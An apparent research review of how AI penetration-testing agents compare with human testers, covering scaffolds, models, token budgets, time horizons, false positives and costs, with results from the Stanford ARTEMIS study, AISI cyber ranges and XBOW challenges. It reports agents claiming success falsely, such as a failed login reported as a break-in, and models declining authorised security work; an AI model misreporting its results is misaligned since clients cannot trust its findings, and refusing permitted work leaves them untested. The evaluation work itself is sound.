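| Successful changes of path | 0.4 | 2.6 |

In a separate test with GPT-5.2 throughout, adding the difficulty score and its search method raised the number of machines the agent fully controlled from 9 to 11. Since the model stayed the same, at least some of the earlier failures came from how the scaffold organised the search.

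The scoring rule can also make an agent give up too early. The one machine that PentestGPT v2 never controlled required an attack on a custom game protocol with no public documentation. The agent identified the right service, but the scaffold dropped that path after three failed attempts. The score did not separate hopeless paths from those that needed a new idea. Deng and colleagues call this problem the "Creativity Barrier" and do not expect better search alone to solve it.

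### Evidence from newer models

The models in the Wiz and Irregular study date from 2025, and newer ones do much better on contained targets. Sperisen and colleagues gave Claude Code, running on Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the flag challenges from RAND's earlier study. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. These included the harder challenges, which people using 2025 chatbots had almost never solved in eight hours. The results don't show how much of this improvement came from choosing better approaches.

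*Big Enough to Break Out* has more direct evidence of a newer agent changing course. On the machine where Kimi K2.5 spent six rounds on one way of gaining full control, Claude Opus 4.8 with a newer scaffold succeeded in every admitted trial. In one run, it tried a related route, found that it didn't work, and then gained control with a password it had recovered. The cause of the improvement is uncertain because both the model and the scaffold had changed, and Opus may have seen published solutions to the machine.

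*Watching Agents Work*, Koyalwar's August 2026 audit for the security company ProjectDiscovery, examined how newer models, given no source code or hints, failed on 54 practice websites. In 46 of 54 failed runs, the agent attacked the right flaw but could not finish. Only one run failed because the agent did not discover the flaw. This is strong evidence that looking in the wrong place is no longer the usual reason for failure on a single website. But each agent had only one site to attack, so the audit did not test how agents choose among many targets.

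Koyalwar also found that half of all successful runs departed from the route the challenge's designer had intended, sometimes by using a different exploit. These departures don't necessarily show creativity, because the agent didn't know the intended route and may have found another one first.

The evidence on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is less direct. Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) finds a clear jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but no clear evidence of a similar jump in discovering them. Several of the benchmarks behind the seven-month estimate give the model a description of the flaw, which removes most of the decision about where to look. Companies using the model did find many more vulnerabilities, but they also spent much more on the search.

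Simulated networks are more relevant because an agent has to find the whole attack path itself. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all ten. That shows progress in completing long attacks. Epoch AI's review does not compare these attempts with human ones, so it can't show whether the model changes approach as well as a professional would.

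At least one newer agent still has trouble deciding when to stop exploring. *Big Enough to Break Out* describes three trial runs with Claude Opus 5 on a longer practice machine, each of which used up its budget of 60 decisions without gaining full control. The agent created 56 to 59 tasks per run, nearly all of them to examine or test the same two services. The final records of two runs contain no exploitation tasks, and the third run's record contains four, none of which produced a foothold.

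The agent kept dividing the same areas into smaller pieces without committing to an attack. It never repeated a task exactly, and it returned to a service only after new evidence, so it had not forgotten its earlier work. The scaffold's maintainers had reported the same repeated dividing in their own run on this machine. The researchers did not try Opus 5 with another scaffold, so the problem may come from how this scaffold divides the work.

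## How long each side keeps working

Persistence in a penetration test can mean continuing to work while time remains, returning to a lead set aside earlier, or repeating an approach that has already failed. The first two help a tester find flaws. The third is an error, though it is easy to mistake for diligence because the tester stays busy. The agent in the Wiz and Irregular incident worked for an hour without a break, but on the wrong directories.

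### When the agents stopped in the Stanford study

The professionals in the Stanford study submitted findings throughout their allotted time. Codex reported that it was finished in under 20 minutes, and CyAgent in just under two hours.

Codex made four valid findings in those 20 minutes, while the average professional made about seven in ten hours, and its total score was only 0.4 points below P10's. It probably could not have kept up that pace, because the simpler agents mostly reported flaws that a scanner can detect. But ARTEMIS A1, which ran on the same GPT-5 model, went on to find and exploit harder flaws, so Codex stopped when its model could still have found more.

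The instructions may have contributed. The professionals had agreed to work for at least ten hours, but the agents' prompt didn't say how long to work. A professional with the same prompt might also have stopped when the easy findings ran out. Codex is also a coding assistant, and Lin and colleagues note that such tools often check back with the user long before they have achieved much. In this study, nobody was there to tell Codex to continue.

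Professionals who were active for longer did not tend to get better results. The researchers counted someone as active if they had typed within a three-minute window, which leaves out time spent reading or thinking. Some people started a scan and came back later for the results, while others investigated by hand as the scan ran. With only ten people, a correlation would have to be above about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

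### How ARTEMIS worked for 16 hours

Lin and colleagues expected ARTEMIS's models to stop early too, and built the scaffold to deal with this. Before the test begins, ARTEMIS breaks the task into a long, nested to-do list, which helps the supervisor stay on course. The supervisor can call a "finished" command when it decides it has found enough or can find nothing more. If time remains, the scaffold summarises the work so far, clears the model's context and starts a new session from the summary. In the A2 configuration, the scaffold also changes the supervisor model between sessions to get more varied ideas.

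ARTEMIS kept working because its scaffold made it continue when the model would have treated the work as done and stopped. This did not improve the model's ability to tell when to stop, so on a network with nothing left to find, ARTEMIS would keep searching until time ran out.

ARTEMIS usually went longer between valid findings than the professionals did. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign of impressive long-running work, but it could also mean hours of fruitless effort. The researchers do not say what the six unscored hours at the end of each run produced, which would have been useful evidence.

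### Following up leads

A good tester can lose a lead, as P2 did with a directory server. Early in the test, P2 looked through the first scan results and logged that the server was "less interesting but still worth investigating later". P2 then noticed a badly configured mail server in the same results, tested it and reported a critical flaw. P2 was right to test the mail server first, but should have gone back to the directory server and never did.

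It may have kept P2 out of second place. Other professionals reported three directory flaws, and the assessors rated two of them critical, with a difficulty of 1 for both detection and exploitation. Exploiting a flaw like those earned 1 + 1 + 8 = 10 points, which would have raised P2's score from 90.0 to 100.0, above A2's 95.2. The third flaw was low-severity and worth 4 points, which would have left P2 just behind A2 at 94.0.

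ARTEMIS handled the same kind of lead differently. When a scanning sub-agent reported an exposed directory server, the supervisor decided to launch another sub-agent immediately to attack it. ARTEMIS had an average of 2.8 sub-agents working at once, so it could pursue a new lead before finishing an old one. A person working alone has to remember the new lead or write it down. Even so, only A2 reported the directory flaw.

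ARTEMIS was less thorough once a lead had produced a result. Lin and colleagues write that it tended to submit a finding immediately, while the top professionals were more likely to deepen their foothold or use it to reach other systems. The instruction to log every vulnerability may have encouraged this habit, which contributed to ARTEMIS's miss on the remote-control device.

Not all the professionals were thorough either. Some jumped between vulnerabilities without analysing them fully, and the weaker ones relied on automated tools without checking the results. The researchers did not count how many leads each side noticed, pursued and dropped. P2's directory server and ARTEMIS's remote-control device illustrate two habits but don't show how common either is.

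### Loops in AI-assisted teams

In the NeuroGrid contest, Hack The Box found that lower-performing AI-assisted teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams (Mitchell, 2026, *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*). Hack The Box reports that the slower AI-assisted teams often got stuck in unproductive loops, which it links to limited oversight and unfamiliarity with the tools.

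Loops may explain only part of the delay. Hack The Box also found that AI sometimes helped weaker teams solve more challenges. If the extra challenges were harder, they would have taken longer and lowered the teams' average speed even without loops.

When an agent got stuck in a loop, its supervisor had also failed, because they could have stopped it or suggested something else. An experienced supervisor is more likely to recognise a dead end. Experience may matter less with newer agents, since Sperisen and colleagues found that people without security expertise could use them to solve even the harder challenges in RAND's tests.

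### Time horizons

Researchers often measure an agent's ability to complete long tasks by its time horizon, the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a human expert would need. The research non-profit METR developed the method for software tasks, and other groups have adapted it to hacking.

To calculate a time horizon, researchers time experts on a set of tasks or estimate how long they would take. They then run the model on the same tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures. In a simple form, the curve is:

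Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the expert's time for the task, h is the model's time horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is 50%), and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a model with a three-hour horizon would complete 86% of half-hour tasks and 20% of 12-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80% reliability would be 45 minutes.

An agent's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take humans. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out that it is not the time an agent can work unattended. An agent with a three-hour horizon might finish a three-hour task in ten minutes, or take all day.

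The time a task takes people is an imperfect measure of how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for AI hardly rose with human time. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

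The Lyptus study applied the method to 291 hacking tasks, using timings from its ten professionals. It found a three-hour horizon for the best models of early 2026 in attempts limited to two million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. With ten million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder. The study estimates that horizons double every 5.7 months, and at that rate the same increase would take about ten months without the extra tokens.

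Some of that increase may have come from trying again. According to the summary *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, the researchers reran only the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, so its earlier successes still counted. If b is 1 and a second attempt is independent of the first, a retry with the original two million tokens would have raised the horizon from 3.1 hours to about 7.5. The real effect would be smaller, because a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. A fairer test would have given the model two attempts at each budget.

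Horizons from different sets of tasks are not comparable. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025), an early account of the research behind the Lyptus study, gives a horizon of six minutes for the best models in June 2025. An increase from six minutes to three hours in about eight months would be thirtyfold, but the Lyptus trend predicts less than a threefold increase. Much of the difference must come from changes in the tasks and methods.

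### What a larger budget adds

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied the effect of budgets more directly. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular ran older and newer models on their private hacking tasks with an unusually large budget of 50 million tokens per attempt. They also used a tool that compressed the agent's history so that the agent could keep track of a long run.

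The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of the 4.6 doublings. If the pattern continued, reaching 50% would take about 650 million tokens.

Newer models were still solving new tasks late in their runs. About 8% of AISI's tasks needed between 10 and 50 million tokens. These late successes are more important than the lack of any decline in cumulative successes, which can't fall as the budget grows because a solved task stays solved. Before November 2025, extra budget had rarely changed results much, since many models lost track of their progress or failed to recover from mistakes. In the new tests, older models again gained less from extra budget than newer ones.

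AISI found a similar pattern on simulated networks. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on two of them, including a company network where a full attack takes 32 steps. With 10 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and AISI saw no sign of a plateau.

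Luck mattered about as much as budget. In *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, Bowley notes that Opus 4.6's runs on this network ranged from 11 to 22 steps, with an average of 15.6. That average is about six steps more than the 9.8 reached with a tenth of the budget, while the best run beat the worst by 11.

### Budget and persistence

A budget limits how long an agent can work, but the agent may not use all of it or use it well. Codex would have gained nothing from a larger budget in the Stanford study, because it chose to stop. GPT-5.5, on the other hand, clearly needed one in a later AISI test. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, it always solved five of the six longest tasks, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

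A larger budget can also let an agent continue the same mistake for longer. AISI and Irregular divided the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. On difficult challenges, this cost per success fell at first as the budget grew, because more attempts had time to succeed, and then rose. The rise fits their expectation that some of the extra work only prolongs runs in which the agent has already made a fatal error or taken a fruitless approach. Claude Opus 5 kept working to the end of its three stalled runs in *Big Enough to Break Out*, but with a larger budget it might only have kept examining the same two services.

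A success rate that rises with run length is not evidence that persistence helps if several shorter runs would have done as well. One run of 50 million tokens costs about as much as five runs of 10 million. The long run lets an agent build on what it has learned, while the short runs give it five chances to start in a better direction. AISI's 8% figure suggests that some tasks need the long run, but a direct comparison at equal cost would be stronger evidence.

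None of these studies measured how much people gain from extra time on the same tasks. The professionals in the Stanford study were still submitting findings late in their ten hours, so they would probably have found more in a longer test.

### The newest results

The best agents can now do useful work for much longer than those in the Stanford study. Early 2026 models still had trouble with long attacks. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, GPT-5.2-Codex showed knowledge of the individual techniques but was unreliable at putting them in order and adapting them over a long attack.

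By May 2026, AISI's tasks were too short to measure the best models. The institute uses a stricter horizon, set at 80% reliability, and in February it had estimated that this horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded that trend. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens, and the longest would take an expert 12 hours. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon. The human data are also limited, because AISI had timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and had few timings for the longest ones.

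The latest test took place on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built with stronger defences and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the counts:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time |
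|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – |

The times come from *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), which also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. The model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Long hours are a poor measure of skill, because GPT-6 Astra worked almost three times as long as its successor to reach the same result.

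AISI says that in these runs the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulated networks. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt, although AISI says more time, more tokens or different prompting might have helped.

The conditions were easier than on a live network because OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was responding, and a configuration mistake gave the agents more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI reports no human attempts on Zero Energy, so the test doesn't show how long a professional would need.

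The agents could also check whether they were finished, because their task was to recover the scrambled password of one administrator account. Codex had no such goal on the Stanford network. Zero Energy shows that newer agents can work productively for many hours towards a fixed target, but it did not test whether they would stop too early when asked to find everything.

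## Whether an error comes from the model, the scaffold or the test

An error seen in one agent is evidence about AI agents in general only if it persists when the model, scaffold and test conditions change. The ideal experiment would run many models in many scaffolds, several times each, and have human testers attempt the same targets. Nobody appears to have done that. The Stanford study covers a small part of it, and several 2026 studies without human testers add more.

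### The Stanford study as a partial experiment

The table arranges the agents' total scores by scaffold and model.

| Scaffold | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents, mixed supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 53.2 (A1) | – | 95.2 (A2) |
| Codex | 38.6 | – | – |
| CyAgent | 19.4 | 23.6 | – |

Lin and colleagues attribute the 42-point gap between the ARTEMIS runs, A1 and A2, to the models, particularly to a difference in security knowledge between Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. The other results give this explanation little support. A2 had four other models taking turns as supervisor, so the runs differed in more than one way. Only CyAgent ran on each of the two models alone, and its scores differed by 4.2 points.

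The scaffold seems to matter more, since GPT-5 scored almost three times as high in ARTEMIS as in CyAgent. But running time differed too. ARTEMIS's sub-agents are a modified version of Codex, so ARTEMIS's lead over Codex came from what Lin and colleagues built around the sub-agents and from working for ten hours instead of 20 minutes. Restarting Codex each time it stopped would have shown how much of the lead came from time alone.

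On Cybench, the set of flag challenges, the pattern was different:

| Scaffold | Model | Challenges solved |
|---|---|---|
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55% |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 48.6% |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 45.9% |
| CyAgent | Claude Opus 4.1 | 38% |
| CyAgent | Claude Opus 4 | 38% |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% |
| CyAgent | o3-mini | 22.5% |

Here the model made a large difference and the scaffold almost none. The two GPT-5 percentages correspond to 18 and 17 of the 37 challenges, so ARTEMIS's advantage was probably a single challenge. Lin and colleagues say that ARTEMIS improves planning and execution on a complex network but adds no security knowledge, so they did not expect it to help much with puzzles on one machine. The table is also evidence against their explanation of A2's lead, because CyAgent solved more challenges with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4.

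With only one live run per combination, chance could explain even the 42-point gap. *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) ran a small hacking agent five times per model on a practice network. With Claude Opus 4.7, the agent compromised an average of 38 accounts an hour, with a standard deviation of 20, or 53% of the average. If ARTEMIS's scores varied as much around an average of 74, two runs of the same configuration would typically differ by about 44 points. Its total scores over ten hours may well vary less, but a single run can't show whether they do. By contrast, UK AISI gave each of nine models at least ten runs on its 32-step simulated network.

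The precision figures don't show a single cause either. In ARTEMIS, GPT-5 was less precise than the Claude-based configuration (55% against 82%), but in CyAgent it was more precise than Claude Sonnet 4 (80% against 57%).

### Zero scores that did not measure skill

Three agents in the Stanford study scored zero, including Claude Code and MAPTA, which declined the task. ARTEMIS ran on the same underlying models without a refusal, so the scaffold and its instructions affected whether a model would do the work. MAPTA's zero is also a poor guide to its ability. *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) notes that MAPTA solved 80 of XBOW's 104 web challenges with GPT-5, the model it used in the Stanford study.

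Incalmo stalled because its scaffold follows a rigid plan of tasks. This was a real failure, but GPT-5 got past the same stage in the other scaffolds, so the model alone did not cause it. Incalmo and MAPTA also accept only a list of targets, so neither received the full instructions given to the other agents.

A refusal can also depend on who is asking. A provider's restrictions blocked some early trials in *Big Enough to Break Out* before Anthropic approved the researchers for security work. The paper records these trials as provider failures and excludes them from the agent's results. That is the right choice for a study of errors, although a client whose agent refuses to work still gets no test.

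Scaffold faults can be harder to spot than refusals. In the same study, the newer scaffold at first rejected tasks that told the agent not to take a certain action, because it treated any mention of the action as a request to perform it. Without the logs, the result could have looked like poor planning by the model.

### Changing one part at a time

Dhakal and colleagues at Kroda Labs ran a cleaner experiment. They gave XBOW's 104 challenges to three general-purpose coding agents, Codex, OpenCode and Pi. They first kept the model fixed and changed the scaffold, then kept Codex as the scaffold and changed the model. Each combination attempted the full set twice.

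| Scaffold | Model | First pass | Second pass | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi | GPT-5 | 58 | 46 | 65 |
| OpenCode | GPT-5 | 57 | 54 | 67 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 70 | 70 | 81 |
| Codex | GPT-5.2 | 84 | 82 | 92 |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 96 | 96 | 99 |

Both the model and the scaffold affected the results. With GPT-5, the average success rate was 50% in Pi and 67% in Codex. Codex may have had an advantage because OpenAI makes both it and the model. Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.5 raised Codex's rate to 92%. The researchers also raised the spending limit from $0.75 to $5 per challenge, but GPT-5.5 solved 89 challenges for $0.75 or less, so the larger budget explains little of the gain. Prior knowledge may explain some of it, because the challenges had been public since 2024, although the flags were new.

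Codex with GPT-5 solved 70 challenges in each of two passes, but only 59 were the same. It solved another 22 in only one pass, although nothing changed between the two. Anyone who studied a single pass could have blamed the model or the scaffold for missing challenges that the same setup solved in the other pass.

Security-specific instructions also lowered the number of challenges solved. Dhakal and colleagues tried two sets of them with Codex and GPT-5. The number solved fell from 70 in both passes under the default instructions to 64 and 58 with one set, and 60 and 68 with the other.

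Specialised scaffolds sometimes help. MAPTA's published score is 9.6 percentage points above the Codex average with GPT-5, and PentestGPT v2's is 5.2 points above the Codex average with GPT-5.2. These margins are rough because Dhakal and colleagues did not rerun either system and had to repair about 40 of the targets.

Other specialised scaffolds also seem to hold a model back. Deng and colleagues tested four older scaffolds with GPT-5.2 on the same challenges, and the scaffolds solved between 43% and 61%. Codex solved 80% with the same model in the Kroda Labs tests. The conditions were not identical, but the gap is wide. A researcher who tested only the older scaffolds would see many failures that GPT-5.2 could avoid with Codex.

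Deng and colleagues argue that scaffolds matter less as models improve. Across five scaffolds, completion rates ranged from 27% to 39% with GPT-4o and from 40% to 49% with GPT-5. They report that the gap between the best and worst scaffolds fell from 44% to 22.5% of the worst scaffold's rate. In percentage points, the gap fell less sharply, from 12 to 9.

A further complication is that the best model for one scaffold may not suit another. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, compared 13 open-source scaffolds on a selection of XBOW's challenges, then tried five models in two of them. The scores are points for solved challenges:

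| Model | CTFSOLVER | XBow-Comp |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 106 | 99 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.2 | 91 | 68 |
| DeepSeek Chat v3.2 | 88 | 75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84 | 94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74 | 55 |

Gemini came fourth in one scaffold and second in the other. GPT-5.2 came last in both, but it scored 19 points lower in XBow-Comp than in the other scaffold. In XBow-Comp, it wrote its own code for many tasks instead of using the tools provided. An agent's error profile therefore applies to a specific combination of model and scaffold, and may not hold if either changes.

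### How the test affects which errors appear

Deng and colleagues sorted their 200 failed runs into two groups. In 42%, the agent had a sound idea but lacked a tool or knowledge it needed, or used a tool wrongly. In the other 58%, it had what it needed but planned badly or lost track of earlier results.

How many failures better tools could fix depended heavily on the target. On XBOW's web challenges, which usually take one to three steps, better tools resolved 68% of the failures. On Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a practice network of five Windows servers where attacks take five to ten steps, 79% of the failures persisted whatever tools the agents had. Someone who tested the agents on only one of these targets would therefore blame their tools if it was the web challenges and their planning if it was GOAD.

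The choice of task can affect success more than the model or scaffold does, at least for coding agents. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) covers three models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. The shares would be different for hacking, or for models further apart in ability, but they are a reason not to draw conclusions from a handful of targets.

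That warning applies to the ten websites in the Wiz and Irregular study. The failure to search public code persisted when the model changed, but Wiz Research and Irregular used the same scaffold throughout, so the failure could come from a weakness shared by 2025 models or from that scaffold.

### Differences that come from the interface

Two of the Stanford study's clearest contrasts between ARTEMIS and people involved web pages that ARTEMIS could read only as text. It reported the failed login as a success and missed the remote-control page. The text-only interface can't be the whole explanation, because ARTEMIS found the remote-control flaw in two of five trials with hints, still without a graphical browser.

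No published study appears to have tested an agent that can operate a screen on those same pages, so the newer evidence is indirect. XBOW's challenges include 23 that involve running a script in a visitor's browser. In the Kroda Labs tests, Codex's success rate on these rose from 72% with GPT-5 to 96% with GPT-5.5, although Codex had no special component for checking results in a browser. Better models can evidently work around a missing browser on some tasks. That may not help with a remote desktop, which the agent receives as a picture.

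Access to a screen doesn't fix other weaknesses either. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, a person ran the older agent's commands and described any graphical page to it. The agent still stalled on two of the three machines because it misread evidence or stuck with a failing approach.

### Old targets, newer models

RAND's retest followed a trial reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, researchers gave 157 people three multi-stage hacking challenges. Half could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as chatbots. On the easiest challenge, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical users, but the trial's estimates were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder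 challenges, with or without AI. The models refused requests from half of the people who had access to them.

In the June 2026 retest by Sperisen and colleagues, Claude Code with newer models solved them all, each in under an hour. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people stepped in only to deal with hung processes.

The participants in the original trial were novices and technical users rather than professional penetration testers, though some had a background in cybersecurity. The retest is strong evidence that these challenges became much easier to solve with AI, but it does not show that an agent would beat an experienced tester on them.

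It also can't show how much of the change came from the models. In the trial, a person had to understand the chatbot's advice and act on it, whereas Claude Code ran the commands itself. GPT-5 was one of the trial's chatbots, and in the Kroda Labs tests it solved two-thirds of XBOW's challenges when it worked alone through Codex. A 2025 model working as an agent might therefore have solved some of RAND's challenges too. Running Claude Code on a 2025 model would have separated the effect of the model from that of the scaffold.

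In Deng and colleagues' tests on GOAD, an earlier version of Happe and Cito's agent Cochise took over one of the five servers with GPT-4o and two with GPT-5. A later version took over all three of the network's domains (groups of machines under common administration) in three of five runs with each of two models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Its scaffold is only 630 lines of code, so most of the improvement probably came from the models. Happe and Cito ask whether elaborate security scaffolds only make up for weak models. Some structure still seemed useful in their pilot runs, where an even simpler scaffold managed the first break-ins but did not get through a multi-stage attack.

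### The source of false positives

False positives have persisted through changes of model and scaffold more than any other error. In the Stanford study, all five agent runs that reported anything had findings rejected, and the appendix confirms false positives from both models and from both ARTEMIS and CyAgent. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, 8 of the 13 scaffolds produced a false flag at least once, for example by mistaking a string of encoded text for the real flag. Switching to Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 did not eliminate the problem.

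In 2026, the security company Forescout repeated an earlier test of AI models, this time letting them work as agents. Black Hat MEA's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?* reports large gains but says false positives were still common.

The tendency to accept weak evidence of success therefore seems to come mainly from the models, but the number of false findings that reach a client depends much more on the scaffold and the test. Five of the 13 scaffolds produced no false flags, and the commercial agents from Aikido and XBOW reached 96% and 97% precision when they had the source code. The contrast with professionals measured in 2025 may already have disappeared on targets like those, but there is no newer measurement on a live network.

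### The source of misses and narrow search

Misses have several causes. Retests show that many of the 2025 misses on contained targets came from limits that newer models have overcome. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that models can now solve some of its private challenges that were once unsolvable under its test conditions. The private set includes work on custom network protocols, the kind of target that PentestGPT v2 failed to solve. Other misses are due to chance, as with the 22 challenges that Codex solved in only one pass. On a network of 8,000 machines, time and coverage are also limits, and a better model doesn't remove them.

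Scaffolds narrow an agent's search more than the phrase "AI iterates; humans pivot" implies. One scaffold that Peng and colleagues tested, CHYing, begins with a fixed script that doesn't look for hidden folders. Its planner then builds the attack around the address it was given. Changing the script could correct what an observer might call a lack of imagination. Reference material can also narrow a search. When the researchers removed the knowledge base from a scaffold called Cruiser, its score rose from 42 to 57, because poorly matched entries had been steering it towards the wrong attacks.

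Some of the habit seems to come from the models. As challenges became harder, most of the scaffolds made more attempts with much the same tools instead of changing their methods. But they all ran on the same DeepSeek model, so this shows only that the habit occurs across scaffolds, not that it occurs across models. Claude Opus 5's stalled runs on a longer practice machine show that a newer model can still search unproductively, though perhaps only in that scaffold. GPT-6 Astra's success on Zero Energy makes it doubtful that the 2025 contrast still holds for the best models when they have a clear goal.

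### The source of early stopping

Early stopping depends most clearly on the scaffold. GPT-5 stopped in under 20 minutes in Codex but worked for the full ten hours in ARTEMIS, because ARTEMIS kept restarting it. Dhakal and colleagues saw a smaller difference with the same model, as OpenCode and Pi stopped sooner than Codex on many of the challenges they failed.

Some apparent early stops are not decisions to give up. In one of Peng and colleagues' runs, a missing program triggered an installation prompt. The scaffold could not answer the prompt, so the agent waited until the run ended. In other runs, an agent stopped because it had mistaken ordinary text for the flag, so the early stop resulted from a false positive.

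Newer agents with a fixed goal tend to fail after long efforts rather than by giving up quickly. When Codex ran on GPT-5.5, its failed attempts at XBOW's challenges cost an average of $3.47 and its successful ones $0.44. The coding agents in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* also used 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens in a typical failed run as in a typical successful one. But both tests had a definite finishing point, which Codex lacked on the Stanford network, and nobody appears to have repeated that open-ended task with late-2026 models.

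## Which agent weaknesses matter in practice

The same error can matter more to some people than to others. A small company might buy one penetration test a year and fix whatever the report lists. A false positive wastes a few hours of this company's time, but a missed flaw can do far more harm because the company believes it isn't there until another tester or an intruder finds it.

False positives are a bigger problem for a security team that receives hundreds of findings. Somebody has to check each finding before the team knows whether to ignore it, and this delays work on real flaws. Wrong severity ratings also hurt this team, because they lead it to check findings in the wrong order.

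An attacker needs only one way in, so a missed flaw doesn't matter if the agent finds another. A false positive results in a failed attempt. Failures matter to an attacker mainly when they alert the target's defenders.

Suppose a critical flaw has a 1% chance of causing a $1 million loss before the next test, and checking a finding costs $100. Missing the flaw then costs the company $10,000 on average, as much as checking 100 false positives. The company should prefer a tester who finds the flaw, even if that tester's report contains 50 extra false positives. An unpaid volunteer who checks the findings and would bear none of the loss could reasonably prefer a tester who misses the flaw but reports fewer false positives.

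### The cost of a valid finding

Lin and colleagues report that the AI models ARTEMIS used in the Stanford study cost $291.47 for A1 and $944.07 for A2 over 16 hours, or about $18 and $59 an hour. At those rates, the ten scored hours cost $182 and $590. The ten professionals received $20,000 in total.

A client also has to pay for checking. If each submitted finding costs c dollars to check, whether or not it is valid, then:

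Cost per valid finding = (fee + submissions × c) ÷ valid findings

| Tester | Fee | Submitted | Valid | Cost per valid finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS A1 | $182 | 11 | 6 | $30 + 1.83c |
| ARTEMIS A2 | $590 | 11 | 9 | $66 + 1.22c |
| Ten professionals | $20,000 | 71 | 69 | $290 + 1.03c |

The number in front of c is how many findings the client has to check to get one valid one. A1 is cheapest if a check costs less than about $58, A2 is cheapest between there and about $1,160, and the professionals are cheapest above that. The professionals become cheaper than A1 at about $323 per check.

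Lin and colleagues put the average salary of a US penetration tester at $125,034, or about $60 an hour. If someone on that salary did the checking, A1 would be the cheapest only if a check took less than about an hour. The professionals would be cheaper than A2 only if a check took more than 19 hours.

Most checks are probably much shorter than that. In *AI pentesting in 2026* (2026), a survey by Pentest-Tools.com, which sells testing software, one practitioner describes spending two days on 300 findings from an AI tool, 250 of which were junk. With eight-hour days, that is about three minutes per finding, or $3 at the same hourly rate. Confirming a claimed break-in on a live network would take longer, but seldom 19 hours.

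On these figures, false positives alone rarely make an agent the more expensive choice. But the result changes greatly with some reasonable changes to the model:

| Change to the model | Professionals cheaper than A1 | Professionals cheaper than A2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | above $323 per check | above $1,160 per check |
| Count the professionals' 49 distinct flaws, not their 69 valid findings | above $983 | never |
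| Count only critical findings | above $226 | never |
| Add one person to watch each agent, at $60 an hour | above $198 | above $816 |
| Pay the professionals $60 an hour | above $70 | above $111 |
| Add the watcher and pay the professionals $60 an hour | always | always |

Overlapping findings make the professionals look worse, because a client who hired all ten would pay several times for the same flaw. A client who hired only one would avoid this, and repeated agent runs would also produce overlapping findings.

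A2 also did better on severity. Five of its nine valid findings were critical, compared with two of A1's six. The professionals had 27 critical findings, or about four in ten, judging by the findings' severity scores.

Supervision adds to the cost of using the agents. A member of the research team watched them at all times and could end a session, while someone from the university's IT department monitored the network. Even one watcher at $60 an hour would cost $600 for ten hours, more than either ARTEMIS run cost.

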